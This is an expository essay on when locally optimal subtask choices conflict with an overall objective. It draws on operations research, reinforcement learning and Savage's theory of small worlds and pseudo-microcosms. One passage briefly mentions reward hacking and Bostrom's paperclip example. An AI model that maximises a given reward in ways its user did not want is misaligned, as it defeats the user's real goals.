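# When locally optimal subtask choices conflict with an agent's overall objective

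## What it means for a subtask choice to be optimal

People, firms and computer programs usually solve large problems in parts. Each part has its own end point and measure of success, and whoever works on it tries to do well by that measure. Operations researchers in the early 1950s called this practice sub-optimization. It often serves the whole problem well, but sometimes it does damage even though every part goes exactly as intended. Decision theorists, economists and computer scientists have each worked out some of the conditions that determine which happens.

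A traveller can take either of two flights. Flight A costs $200 but lands after the last train has left, which forces a hotel stay at $150. Flight B costs $260 and lands in time for the train. A traveller looking for the cheapest flight would book A and save $60 on the fare, but B makes the whole trip cheaper because A costs $350 with the hotel. If the hotel is added to A's price, the traveller can compare only the flights and still choose B.

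The traveller's *overall objective*, the quantity used to judge the whole course of action, is the total cost of the trip. Choosing a flight is a *subtask*, a part of the problem that the traveller solves separately. It ends when the plane lands. The ticket price is the *local criterion*, the measure that ranks the options inside the subtask. The ticket price leaves out the *continuation value*, the expected overall value of what follows from the situation in which the subtask ends. If costs are counted as negative numbers, the continuation value is −$150 after flight A and zero after flight B.

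Leaving something out of the comparison does not by itself make the choice wrong. If both flights landed late, the hotel would add $150 to each, and A would still be the right choice. If the hotel cost $50, A would total $250 and still be cheaper. The ranking reverses only when the difference in continuation value exceeds the $60 difference in fares.

### The vocabulary of choice

Decision theory describes a choice by means of states, acts and consequences. A *state* is one way the world might turn out to be. Suppose the traveller does not know whether the last train will wait for flight A; then there are two states, one in which it waits and one in which it leaves. The *acts* are booking A and booking B. A *consequence* is what an act brings about in a given state, so that booking A costs $200 if the train waits and $350 if it leaves, while booking B costs $260 either way. A *probability*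 expresses how likely the traveller thinks a state is, and a *utility* expresses how good a consequence is, here simply the cost with a minus sign. *Expected utility*, in the definition of the handbook entry *Decision Theory*, weights the utility of each possible outcome of an act by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(act) = Σ p(state) × u(consequence of the act in that state)

If the train leaves with probability q, booking A has an expected utility of −200 − 150q and booking B has −260, so A is better whenever q is below 0.4. A traveller who compares only fares will therefore choose correctly only on some evenings, because the fares do not reflect the railway timetable. The two states are a simplification, since much else could happen on the way. The statistician Leonard Savage called such a simplified description a small world.

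Sequential decisions need a second set of terms, taken from reinforcement learning, a class of methods by which a program learns from numerical rewards how to act over time. The definitions below follow Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Here, "state" changes meaning and refers to the agent's current situation.

| Term | Meaning | In the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | States, the actions open in each, rewards, and probabilities of the next state that depend only on the present state and action | From "no ticket", booking A leads to "landed, no train" |
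| Reward | The number that the agent receives for a step | −200 for booking A, −150 for the hotel |
| Discount factor, γ | A number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay | At γ = 0.9, a hotel bill one step away counts as −135 |
| Policy | A rule that says what to do in each state | Take the train if there is one, otherwise the hotel |
| Value function | The expected sum of discounted rewards from a state onward, under a given policy | "Landed, no train" has the value −150 |

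The continuation value is the value function evaluated at the state in which a subtask ends, and the discount factor γ determines its weight. With γ = 0 the agent is, in Murphy's term, myopic, and it books A because it ignores the hotel bill. In general the bill counts as 150γ, so B becomes the better choice once γ exceeds 0.4. This threshold is the same as for the train because discounting by γ is equivalent to assuming that the process stops at the next step with probability 1 − γ, so the traveller in effect expects to pay the bill with probability γ.

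The best achievable value of a state, written V\*, satisfies Bellman's equation:

V\*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ E V\*(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and E is the expected value. An agent that maximises the bracketed sum at every step follows an optimal policy, even though it looks only one step ahead. The same reasoning applies to a subtask that lasts k steps, where the sum consists of the discounted rewards earned during the subtask plus γ^k times V\* of the state in which it ends. A local choice can therefore always be optimal for the overall objective if its criterion includes the correct continuation value.

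V\* is hard to obtain because computing it means solving the rest of the problem, and an agent that could do that would have little reason to divide the problem into subtasks. V\* is also defined by optimal behavior afterwards, which the agent may not follow. If a traveller who misses the train will in fact panic and take a $300 taxi, they should count the taxi fare instead of the hotel bill when evaluating flight A.

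### Why agents divide problems

*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that an agent would gain nothing by dividing a task if planning took no effort. For example, an office worker who has to post a letter could work out a direct route to the post office, or walk first to a familiar café from which the rest of the route is easy to plan. Going to the café first takes less planning, but the walk may be longer. In the paper's model, each leg of a journey gets a score that falls with the length of the path and the running time of the planning method. The best set of subgoals is the one with the highest average score over all the journeys the person may have to make.

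Whether a subgoal helps depends on how the agent plans. In a simple grid, a subgoal at the midpoint reduced the work of breadth-first search, which explores outward from the start in order of distance. It increased the work of a random walk, which is likely to reach the goal without passing through the midpoint. Correa and colleagues also ran an experiment with 806 people and 30 different networks. Their account fitted the responses better than two rival theories of what an ideal agent would do, but a rule of thumb, choosing places that lie on many shortest paths, fitted best. These were route-finding tasks, where a badly placed subgoal does little more than add some steps. The results are good evidence that people divide tasks to save effort, but weaker evidence of what they lose by doing so when more is at stake.

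Outside such puzzles, solving the whole problem directly is often infeasible. In his 1953 address *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, RAND Corporation economist Roland McKean explained that full optimization would require comparing every possible use of one's resources at the same time, together with every outside event that might affect the result. A firm would have to compare bookkeepers, overhead cranes, pianos and gumdrops, since all of them compete for the same purchasing budget. McKean observed that even a single person first splits an income among food, clothing and housing, then delegates the choice of shoes to himself "in another capacity". This spares him from re-examining the whole household budget for each purchase.

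The number of possible states also makes optimal choices hard for computers to find. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a situation give more than a million states, and each further fact doubles the number. Standard methods can find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of states if the agent can see which state it is in. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* established that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the agent sees the state only in part. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for any of them.

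Lack of time is a separate reason to divide a task into subtasks, even when the agent knows exactly what to do. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and it falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only a few minutes' work when he is interrupted. Simon estimated that if the telephone rings on average once per hundred parts, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Limited context also forces an agent to divide a long job, because a person can keep only so much in mind and a language model can take in only so much text at once.

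In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) said that people cope with intractable problems by replacing abstract goals with tangible subgoals whose achievement they can observe, and by dividing decisions among specialists. They can also look for the optimum of a simplified world or for a satisfactory answer in a more realistic one, and neither approach is better in general. One of his own projects took the first approach. A company that wants steady production under fluctuating demand usually faces a calculation too large to carry out. If all its costs are quadratic, the best rule is linear and easy to compute, and the only thing the company needs to know about future sales is their expected value. This rule is optimal for a company with quadratic costs but at best satisfactory for the actual company.

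When a firm divides its work among departments, one department's choices can affect costs and gains in others. McKean imagined a delivery department that looks for the cheapest way to get machine parts to customers within 48 hours. Running its own trucks might lower production costs by allowing a freer choice of plant sites, or raise transport costs elsewhere because other goods would then travel in part-filled railway cars. The trucks could also carry advertising, which would benefit another department. If the firm already has idle trucks, the true cost of using them is their value in their best other use, which the delivery department may not know. A department can also improve a simple ratio, such as sales per dollar of selling expense, while the firm's profit falls.

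McKean advised the lower level to adopt the criterion that top executives would use if they had to examine the problem themselves. Prices are one way to bring this about, just as adding the hotel to the fare is. He noted that the US Navy had begun to sell clothing and printing to its units instead of handing them out free, so that the units would take the cost into account. But a price corrects a local criterion only as far as it reflects what the choice is worth to the whole organisation. McKean observed that soldiers who buy their clothing from an allowance will look after it much as the Defense Department would wish, but if they had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from the same allowance, they might economise in ways the department would not want.

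### Four problems that look similar

Some failures resemble this one from the outside but have other causes, and other remedies.

The overall objective may itself be wrong. Murphy describes reward hacking, in which an agent maximises the reward it was given but the result is not what the user wanted. The standard example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a machine rewarded for making paperclips that turns the whole world into a paperclip factory. McKean gave a more everyday example, a football player who makes a brilliant 90-yard run to the wrong goal. An objective is at fault if achieving the best possible score on it would still dismay the person who set it. The traveller's objective is not at fault, because the total cost of the trip is what the traveller cares about.

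People who work on different parts of a task may have different goals, but this is hard to distinguish from pursuing different subgoals of a shared goal. In 1934–35 Simon studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's purpose and did not seem to be competing for power, yet they constantly quarrelled over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. One saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, and the other saw it as a place where children could play together with adult guidance. Nobody could measure what an extra dollar would achieve for either use, so each judged spending by a subgoal that he could connect with action. Simon conceded that self-interest can influence the choice of such subgoals, so real cases are often mixed. A usable test is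 that their goals differ if they would still disagree when both could see every consequence of each option for the whole.

A traveller who misreads a fare of $290 as $190 has made a mistake in applying the local criterion. To distinguish such a mistake from a conflict between the criterion and the overall objective, one can ask whether applying the criterion flawlessly would have prevented the loss. In the flight example it would not, because the more carefully the traveller compares fares, the more certain they are to book A. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, the article on which McKean drew, made the general point that calculating with the wrong criterion answers the wrong question, however well the calculation is done.

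Weakness of will, in the sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, is acting against one's own better judgment. The agent must already judge another option to be better overall at the moment of choosing. Someone who knows that B makes the cheaper trip but books A for the pleasure of a $200 fare is weak-willed, while someone who books A because they never thought about the train is not.

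### The question

In the remaining case, the objective is right, everyone shares it, nobody makes a careless error and everyone acts on their best judgment. Let L be what an option contributes within the subtask and C the continuation value it leaves behind. The best choice within the subtask is also best overall if the option with the highest L also has the highest L + C. This is always true when C is the same for every option. When C differs, the agent can align the two by estimating C well enough to include it when comparing options within the subtask. This is harder when C depends on what other people choose in their own subtasks, when the agent's description of the situation is too coarse to show the differences in C, or when subtasks are nested, as in hierarchical reinforcement learning, and C depends on what the level above does next.

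## Savage's small worlds and the condition for consistency

A description that is too coarse may leave out differences in continuation value that a choice depends on. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) tried to work out when a coarse description is good enough. His theory treats every choice as the choice of a complete plan. In one of his examples, a man making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to break in a sixth, which may be rotten. If it is, he will have to decide what to do about breakfast. Savage turns this apparent chain of decisions into a single decision made at the start by listing more acts, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if it is rotten.

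Savage summed up this approach in the proverb "look before you leap" and contrasted it with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, the first proverb leaves a person with only one decision, the *grand decision* of how to live. The person would have to compare every possible policy for the rest of their life, in every detail and against every possible state of the world. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody can do anything remotely like it, even for a picnic or a game of chess, not because the person might later regret the plan. People follow the second proverb by limiting their attention to a world small enough that they can apply the first one within it.

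Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, takes such remarks to mean that Savage restricted his theory to small worlds. Savage's own wording differs slightly. He ridiculed the task of planning a whole life, but kept this grand decision as the subject of his theory because he needed it as a standard. He wrote that any claim to realism depends on the idea that some isolated decisions work like the grand one on a small scale. In Section 5.5 of his book, he examines which ones do, discussing the grand decision "tongue in cheek" as a device for analysing small ones.

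### Reading probabilities from choices

Savage derived probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences among acts, whereas the usual formula for expected utility takes them as given and uses them to choose an act. He proposed seven postulates, P1 to P7, that a rational person's preferences should satisfy. If they do, we can assign probabilities to events and utilities to consequences so that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

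Savage infers a person's probabilities from the bets he chooses. Suppose someone has taken a brown egg and a white egg from the icebox, and we want to know which he thinks is more likely to be good. Savage would offer him a dollar if an egg of his choice turns out to be good, and would replace both eggs with good ones in any case. If he picks the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good. This works only if the dollar is worth as much to him when the brown egg is good as when the white one is. That is a safe assumption for a dollar and two eggs, but it may not be for larger prizes.

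Savage's main example is a man named Jones, who can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money and go without a car. None of these is a sure enjoyment, though the simplest analysis treats them all as sure and has Jones choose the one he likes best. The convertible is more fragile than the sedan, and makes up for this only if Jones can arrange a long vacation somewhere warm and scenic. If someone in the family falls ill, he may badly need the $1,000. If prices rise steeply, he will be glad to have spent it on a car or almost any other durable goods. Savage concluded that a sure consequence is an idealisation that perhaps nobody can approximate well, and that ordinary decisions have to use uncertain prospects in place of sure consequences. Buying a car is a subtask that ends when Jones owns one, and what the car is worth to him then is a continuation value.

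### Building a small world

Savage next let Jones choose among tickets in several lotteries whose possible prizes are the sedan, the convertible, $1,000 and nothing. Even "nothing" is an uncertain prospect, since it leaves the rest of Jones's life as uncertain as before. To describe this choice as a small world, Savage started from the grand world. Each grand-world state, s, specifies everything that matters to Jones, including the winning numbers, his family's health and the price level. A probability measure, P, gives the likelihood of the states. A grand-world act assigns each state a number, the utility of what happens to Jones in that state, and Jones ranks acts by the expected value, E, of these numbers.

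The first step is to group all grand-world states with the same winning numbers into one small-world state, whatever else differs between them. Grouping removes distinctions between states but leaves no state out. For example, if a dozen eggs include one brown egg and the small world concerns only that egg, the small-world state "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 states of the dozen.

The second step is to fix a finite list of prizes. In the small world a prize is a consequence, something that happens to Jones, but in the grand world it is an act, because what the convertible brings him, for example, depends on s. A cash prize gives him a choice among many purchases, and Savage let the best of these represent the whole set.

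A small-world act assigns a prize to each small-world state, as a lottery ticket does. To translate it into a grand-world act, take any state s, find the group it belongs to, see which prize the ticket pays there, and look up what that prize is worth in s. Jones prefers one ticket to another exactly when he prefers the grand-world act that corresponds to it, so the small world takes its preferences from the grand world. The expected value of a ticket a is

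E(a) = Σ over prizes k of P(a pays k) × E(k | a pays k)

The last factor is the average worth of prize k in the states where the ticket pays it. This may differ from E(k), its average worth over all states. Someone who knows only the convertible's average worth over all states may therefore misjudge a ticket that pays the convertible only in certain states.

Savage then went through the postulates to see which of them hold in every small world built like this.

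| Postulate | What it requires | In a small world |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The person can rank all acts consistently | Automatic |
| P2 | If two acts have the same result in some event, changing that shared result does not alter their ranking | Automatic |
| P3 | Learning that an event has occurred does not change the preference between two prizes | Needs checking |
| P4 | Which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize | Needs checking, unless there are at most two prizes |
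| P5 | The person prefers some prize to some other | Needs checking |
| P6 | The person can divide the world into events so improbable that changing an act's prize in any one of them leaves a definite preference intact | Needs checking |
| P7 | An act that is at least as good as each possible consequence of another act is at least as good as that act | Automatic with a finite list of prizes |

P1 and P2 hold automatically because every small-world act corresponds to a grand-world act, and Jones already ranks those by expected value. P5 fails only if he does not care which prize he gets. P6 holds if the description includes a long enough series of coin tosses, since any particular sequence of heads and tails can be made as improbable as one likes. Whether P3 and P4 hold depends on how the worth of the prizes varies across small-world states.

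### What a failure of P3 costs

To explain P3, Savage described a person who is about to go on a picnic with friends and can afford either a tennis racket or a swimsuit. The person prefers the swimsuit, but would prefer the racket on learning that the picnic will not be near water. If owning the racket and owning the swimsuit count as consequences, this news reverses a preference between consequences, and P3 fails. Savage answered that buying either one is an act, not a consequence. The consequences are such things as a refreshing swim, or sitting on a beach with a useless new racket while everyone else is in the water. News about the place does not change anyone's preference between these consequences.

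To illustrate the loss from treating the possessions as consequences anyway, suppose that the beach and the park are equally likely and that the racket is now the better buy on average.

| | Worth at the park | Worth at the beach | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Swimsuit | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

An agent that assigns each possession a fixed value equal to its average will never take the swimsuit. It values "always racket" at 2.5 and "suit at the beach, racket at the park" at ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 2.5 = 2, although the second plan is actually worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 4 = 3.5. It also assigns a value of 2 to taking the racket to the beach and the swimsuit to the park, which is actually worth 0.5, so it cannot distinguish the best plan from the worst.

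If the shop closes before the friends have settled on a place, the person has to buy one item or the other without knowing where it will be used, and comparing the averages, 2.5 and 1.5, is correct. The error arises only when the choice can depend on the place. An agent that uses fixed averages gains nothing from finding out where the picnic will be, because it would buy the racket in either case.

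### The probability of a pseudo-microcosm

A small world can satisfy P3 even if the value of its prizes varies between events. One prize may be three times as valuable in one event as in another and still be better than the alternative in both. Savage called a small world that satisfies all seven postulates a *pseudo-microcosm*. His theorem applies to it, so exactly one probability measure fits the person's choices within it, but that measure may differ from P.

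To find it, take two prizes g and h, of which h is the better, and consider a bet that pays h if event B occurs and g if it does not. The bet is worth

P(B) E(h | B) + P(not B) E(g | not B)

Prize g by itself is worth E(g) = P(B) E(g | B) + P(not B) E(g | not B). Solving this for the last term and substituting the result into the value of the bet gives

E(g) + P(B) E(h − g | B)

Every bet with these two prizes includes the same E(g). The person will therefore prefer to bet on whichever event has the larger P(B) E(h − g | B). If B is certain, this quantity equals E(h − g), so dividing by E(h − g) gives a scale that runs from 0 to 1:

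Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

Q has all the properties of a probability. It is never negative, because P3 ensures that h is no worse than g in any event that matters. It equals 1 for the whole world, and the Q-values of mutually exclusive events add up. Anyone who uses Savage's method with the two eggs to infer the person's beliefs from bets on h and g will get Q. Q combines how likely the person thinks B is with how much more h is worth than g when B occurs.

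P4 requires that the person's choice of which event to bet on stays the same when the prizes change. Together with P6, this makes Q the same for every pair of prizes. For any two prizes f and f′ and any event B, then,

P(B) E(f − f′ | B) = Q(B) E(f − f′)

This equation also settles the utilities. Let an act a pay prize k in the event Aₖ. Its value is E(g) plus the sum of the terms P(Aₖ) E(k − g | Aₖ), and by the equation each of these equals Q(Aₖ) × [E(k) − E(g)]. Since the Q(Aₖ) add up to 1, the terms in E(g) cancel, which leaves

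E(a) = Σ Q(Aₖ) E(k)

Therefore, in any pseudo-microcosm, U(f) = E(f) is a utility, which Savage found "somewhat surprising". An agent can give each prize a single value, its average worth in the grand world, and ignore how that worth varies, yet still calculate the exact value of every act in the small world, provided that it uses Q as its probability.

### The condition for a true microcosm

Savage reserved the name *microcosm* for a small world that satisfies the postulates and in which Q equals P as well. Setting the two equal in the equation above gives the condition

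E(f − f′ | B) = E(f − f′)

for all prizes f and f′ and every event B that has a positive probability. The difference in worth between any two prizes must on average be the same whichever small-world event occurs. The prizes may still gain or lose value as long as they do so together. A hotel bill that follows both flights, for example, does not affect which flight the traveller should take.

In a pseudo-microcosm, checking one pair of prizes with different average values is enough, because Q is the same for all pairs. Savage added that the condition alone nearly makes a small world a microcosm, since it implies every postulate except P6.

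To show that a pseudo-microcosm can fail the condition, Savage used a square whose sides have length 1. A grand-world state is a point (x, y) in the square, and the probability of a region is its area. The small world records x and ignores y, so each of its states is a vertical line. The prizes are zero and a few non-negative multiples of one positive function h(x, y). The difference between any two prizes is then itself a multiple of h, so the better prize is better everywhere, and every pair of prizes ranks bets on events in the same order. P3 and P4 therefore hold. Under P, all values of x are equally likely. Under Q, they have the density

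q(x) = ∫ h(x, y) dy / ∫∫ h(x, y) dx dy

The small world is a microcosm only if q(x) = 1 for every x, and Savage said this will "not at all typically" be so. For instance, if h(x, y) = 4xy, then q(x) = 2x, and the left half of the square has probability 1/2 under P but 1/4 under Q.

### Taking the wrong probability elsewhere

A case with only two events gives the same figures. Event B has probability 1/2. Prize h is worth 1 if B occurs and 3 if it does not, so its average worth is 2. The only other prize is worth 0. Then Q(B) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

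| Act | True value | Value using Q and a fixed worth of 2 | Value using P and a fixed worth of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h if B, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| h if not B, otherwise 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| h in either case | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With Q, the agent values every act correctly. It also ranks them correctly, because Q was derived from the small world's ranking, which came from the grand world. An agent that used the true probability of B but kept the fixed worth of 2 would be indifferent between the first two acts, making the same mistake as the picnicker who relied on averages.

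Strictly, a world with only two states does not satisfy P6, so the description should also include a series of fair coin tosses independent of B and the prize. These tosses can be used to measure Q. The agent will be indifferent between receiving h if B occurs and receiving h if two tosses both come up heads, since each is worth 0.5. To an observer, and perhaps to the agent itself, this looks like a belief that B has a one in four chance of occurring.

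That belief can cause losses when the agent uses it in another problem. Suppose someone wants to buy from it a bet that pays 1 if B occurs, in units that are worth the same to the agent whether or not B occurs. The agent believes B has a probability of 1/4, so it expects to pay out 0.25 and is willing to sell the bet for 0.30. But B's actual probability is 1/2, so on average the agent pays out 0.50 and loses 0.20 per bet. Its choices in the original problem would not have revealed the error, because all of them were correct.

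More evidence about B does not remove the distortion. The odds on B are 1 to 1 under P and 1 to 3 under Q. If the agent makes an observation that is nine times as likely when B is true as when it is false, and that has no other bearing on what h is worth, the observation multiplies both odds by nine. The odds are then 9 to 1 under P and 3 to 1 under Q, or probabilities of 0.9 and 0.75. The agent has updated correctly but still underestimates B.

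### Dollars and yen

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane argued in a 1990 reply to Savage that this discrepancy comes from the choice of which prizes to treat as constant, not from small worlds, and that it can arise without any grouping of states. In their example, the states are three possible exchange rates between the dollar and the yen. The agent is indifferent between receiving one dollar only in the first state, only in the second or only in the third.

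| Exchange rate | Probability if a dollar has constant value | Probability if a yen has constant value |
|---|---|---|
| $1 = ¥100 | 1/3 | 0.4054 |
| $1 = ¥125 | 1/3 | 0.3243 |
| $1 = ¥150 | 1/3 | 0.2703 |

If a dollar is worth the same to the agent in every state, its indifference means that it considers the three states equally likely. But a dollar exchanges for ¥100 in the first state, ¥125 in the second and ¥150 in the third, so the agent is also indifferent between bets that pay those sums in those states. If a yen is worth the same in every state, the agent must consider the first state the most likely, because a bet on it is just as attractive with a smaller prize. The probabilities are then proportional to 1/100, 1/125 and 1/150, which gives the last column. Both columns fit the same preferences, but their assumptions cannot both be correct, because a dollar and a yen cannot both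 keep a constant value when the exchange rate differs between states.

The reason is that each state's probability and the utility of a prize in that state enter expected utility only as a product. In the two-event case, P pairs a probability of 1/2 with a utility of 1 for h if B occurs, while Q pairs 1/4 with 2, so both products are 0.5. More generally, any other probability measure that gives zero probability to the same events can replace P, as long as the utilities in each state are rescaled to compensate. Savage's theorem yields a unique probability only once someone has decided which consequences count as constant. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) points out that infinitely many more representations become available if utility may also depend on which act the person chooses.

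This reply explains the discrepancy convincingly and shows that the agent's preferences need not be at fault. But an agent that sells the bet for 0.30 still loses money. In effect, it has priced a dollar bet using a probability that applies to yen bets. To avoid this, it would have to keep track of which prizes its probabilities treat as constant in value, and convert those probabilities before using them with other prizes. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane also proved that one can determine a unique utility for each prize in each state without assuming that any prize has a constant value. Their method relies on hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment decides both the prize and the state of the world. An agent can imagine such an experiment settling the exchange rate, but one cannot infer from its actual choices how it would rank these acts.

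According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Savage told the economist Robert Aumann in letters that his discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of the difficulties in assuming that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, quotes another passage from these letters, in which Savage conceded that the consequences he had described to Aumann "are not ultimate". He thought that an ultimate analysis might seem desirable but probably does not exist. His theory nevertheless needs, for every consequence, an act that produces it in all states. *Context-dependent Utilities* (2015) calls this assumption highly problematic.

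### Savage's verdict

The condition for a microcosm refers to expected values over the grand world, so to verify it an agent would apparently have to carry out the analysis that the small world was supposed to make unnecessary. Savage took some comfort in knowing that two prizes with fixed and different grand-world values always satisfy the condition, and that in a pseudo-microcosm one such pair is enough. But a prize with a fixed grand-world value is a sure consequence, and Jones's case had already put these in doubt. A conversation with Francesco Brambilla forced Savage to admit that even the idea of such a consequence requires taking the grand world quite seriously.

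Savage felt sure that the condition held in some cases, such as a lottery in which someone draws numbered tickets from a drum. The numbers affect an ordinary person's life only through the rules of the lottery, so a car or $1,000 is worth as much to that person after one draw as after another. The condition follows whenever the small-world events are statistically independent of what the prizes are worth. Savage wanted a simple way to recognise such independence from a person's preferences, but he did not have one, and he said he had not yet been able to analyse his own confidence formally.

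The consistency condition is less certain to hold in many everyday decisions than in a draw from a lottery drum. If the small-world event is whether Jones gets his vacation, it directly affects how much more a convertible is worth to him than a sedan. Weather, prices and illness can likewise change how much people's options are worth to them. Later writers have questioned whether the grand world is the right standard at all. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) treats small worlds as frameworks that people construct to make judgments, and Modica analyses isolated decisions without reference to a grand world.

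Savage felt that the possibility of being taken in by a pseudo-microcosm was "remote", but gave no argument for this. His view fits uneasily with his remark about the square, where the condition typically fails. He also acknowledged that he could not define a practical criterion, and called this "ground for caution".

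## When refining the description changes the decision

An agent that cannot verify Savage's condition can still ask the narrower question of whether a more detailed description of the same situation would change its choice. The answer depends partly on the formula it uses to value its options and partly on whether it set the missing details aside or never thought of them.

### Consequences that cannot occur in every state

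Savage's theory requires every consequence to have a *constant act*, which produces that consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, show how strange this requirement is. Someone decides at the last moment to fly to a nearby city instead of taking the train, and finds at the airport that the airline has cancelled the flight. If the flight had run, the consequence would have been something like arriving by plane at a certain hour. No act can produce that consequence after the cancellation, but Savage's theory still requires the traveller to value it, or something exactly as good, in that state. In the omelet example, the man would have to value a good six-egg omelet made from five good eggs and a rotten one. He can imagine this, but he would also have to rank it alongside the breakfasts he might really get.

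A vaguer consequence, such as "arriving this evening", would avoid the difficulty, because the train can produce it too. But it leaves out things the traveller may care about, and the more of these a consequence includes, the fewer states it can occur in.

Gaifman and Liu proved that two constant acts are enough, provided that the agent prefers one to the other. One might lead to the status quo, with utility 0, and the other to a prize, with utility 1. Bets between the two reveal the agent's probabilities in the way Savage described. To find the utility of arriving by plane, we can compare a bet on the prize with an arrangement in which the traveller arrives by plane if the flight runs and otherwise keeps the status quo. Suppose the flight runs with probability 0.8, and the traveller is indifferent between this arrangement and a bet that gives the prize in only some of the cases where the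 flight runs, with total probability 0.6. Arriving by plane then has utility 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, and the traveller never had to imagine arriving on a cancelled flight.

However, the method gives utilities only to consequences that some act can produce with positive probability, and it covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences. Gaifman and Liu accept these limits because real decisions involve finitely many options and outcomes. Savage had rejected a similar restriction because the same reasoning would make infinite sets irrelevant to all applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu answer that his theory is a philosophical foundation for probability rather than a piece of applied mathematics.

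They are probably right that an agent choosing among a few options loses little. But the probabilities now depend entirely on the two remaining constant acts. If the prize is worth more to the agent in some states than in others, the method yields the same distorted probabilities as a pseudo-microcosm. The result makes Savage's theory less demanding, but it does not help an agent tell whether its small world is safe.

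### Values that do not depend on the level of detail

Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a theory that has no separate list of consequences. Acts, events and outcomes are all propositions. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, with weights equal to their probabilities given that proposition. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this theory partition invariant, because an agent can divide the possibilities into events E₁, E₂ and so on in any way it likes and still get the same value:

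des(X) = Σ prob(Eᵢ | X) × des(X and Eᵢ)

Suppose the traveller who books flight A for $200 has a 0.4 chance of missing the last train, in which case a hotel room costs $100 or $200 with equal probability. The average total after missing the train is $350, so flight A is worth 0.6 × (−200) + 0.4 × (−350) = −260. Treating the two room prices as separate cases gives 0.6 × (−200) + 0.2 × (−300) + 0.2 × (−400), which is also −260. The results match because each possibility has the same weight however the agent groups it. If ω is a fully specified possibility within Eᵢ, then prob(Eᵢ | X) × prob(ω | X and Eᵢ) = prob(ω | X).

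Joyce notes that Savage's formula is guaranteed to be correct only when the outcomes are detailed enough to settle everything the agent cares about. The picnicker who gave the racket a single average value violated this requirement. Jeffrey's formula instead uses two values, one for having the racket at the beach and one for having it at the park.

Partition invariance ensures that a coarse calculation with correct continuation values needs no further detail, but the agent still has to find those values. The figure of −350 is right only because it is the average of −300 and −400, and a traveller who doesn't know the price of rooms may guess wrong.

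Jeffrey's theory also gives up the unique probabilities of Savage's theorem. Bolker showed that if prob and des fit an agent's preferences, so do

prob′(X) = prob(X) × (1 + c des(X))

des′(X) = des(X) × (1 + c) / (1 + c des(X))

for any number c that keeps 1 + c des(X) safely above zero for every X. For example, suppose an agent considers good news and bad news equally likely and gives them desirabilities of 1 and −1. With c = 1/2, the same preferences fit an agent that gives good news a probability of 3/4 and bad news a desirability of −3. The average is zero in both cases. Only an agent with no limit to how good or bad things could get would escape this ambiguity.

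Joyce replies that other theories yield unique probabilities only under implausible assumptions, such as Savage's constant acts. Jeffrey's theory also yields unique probabilities if one adds axioms about which events the agent considers more likely. Adding them means giving up on deriving all of a person's beliefs from their preferences, but Joyce thinks that attempt was a mistake anyway, because a Buddhist who has extinguished every desire can still think some events unlikely. The ambiguity is a problem mainly for an observer who sees only an agent's choices, since an agent that already has its own probability estimates can use them.

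### Events that the act can influence

A coarse description can also mislead an agent about what its act will change. Suppose the traveller distinguishes only two states, sleeping at home and sleeping in a hotel. Flight A is $60 cheaper than flight B in either state, so it looks better however likely each state is. This comparison wrongly assumes that the states are equally likely under both flights, when the choice of flight largely determines where the traveller sleeps. Jeffrey's formula avoids this mistake by using the probability of each state given the act.

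But such conditional probabilities also include correlations that the act does not cause. Suppose careful people tend to book flight B and rarely lose their luggage. For a traveller who is unsure how careful they are, booking B would be good evidence that their luggage will arrive, but it would not help the luggage arrive. Causal decision theory counts only what an act is likely to cause, so it ignores the luggage when comparing flights.

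Joyce, who favours causal decision theory, objects that its usual versions work only for problems posed in just the right way. The philosopher David Lewis, for example, based his version on *dependency hypotheses*, which specify how the things an agent cares about depend causally on its acts. Gallow (2024) explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that Lewis called a set of states "rich" if adding the true dependency hypothesis to an act and a state would not change their value. People seldom describe their decisions that fully. Joyce argues that a theory for the decisions people really face must work with whatever events they have in mind.

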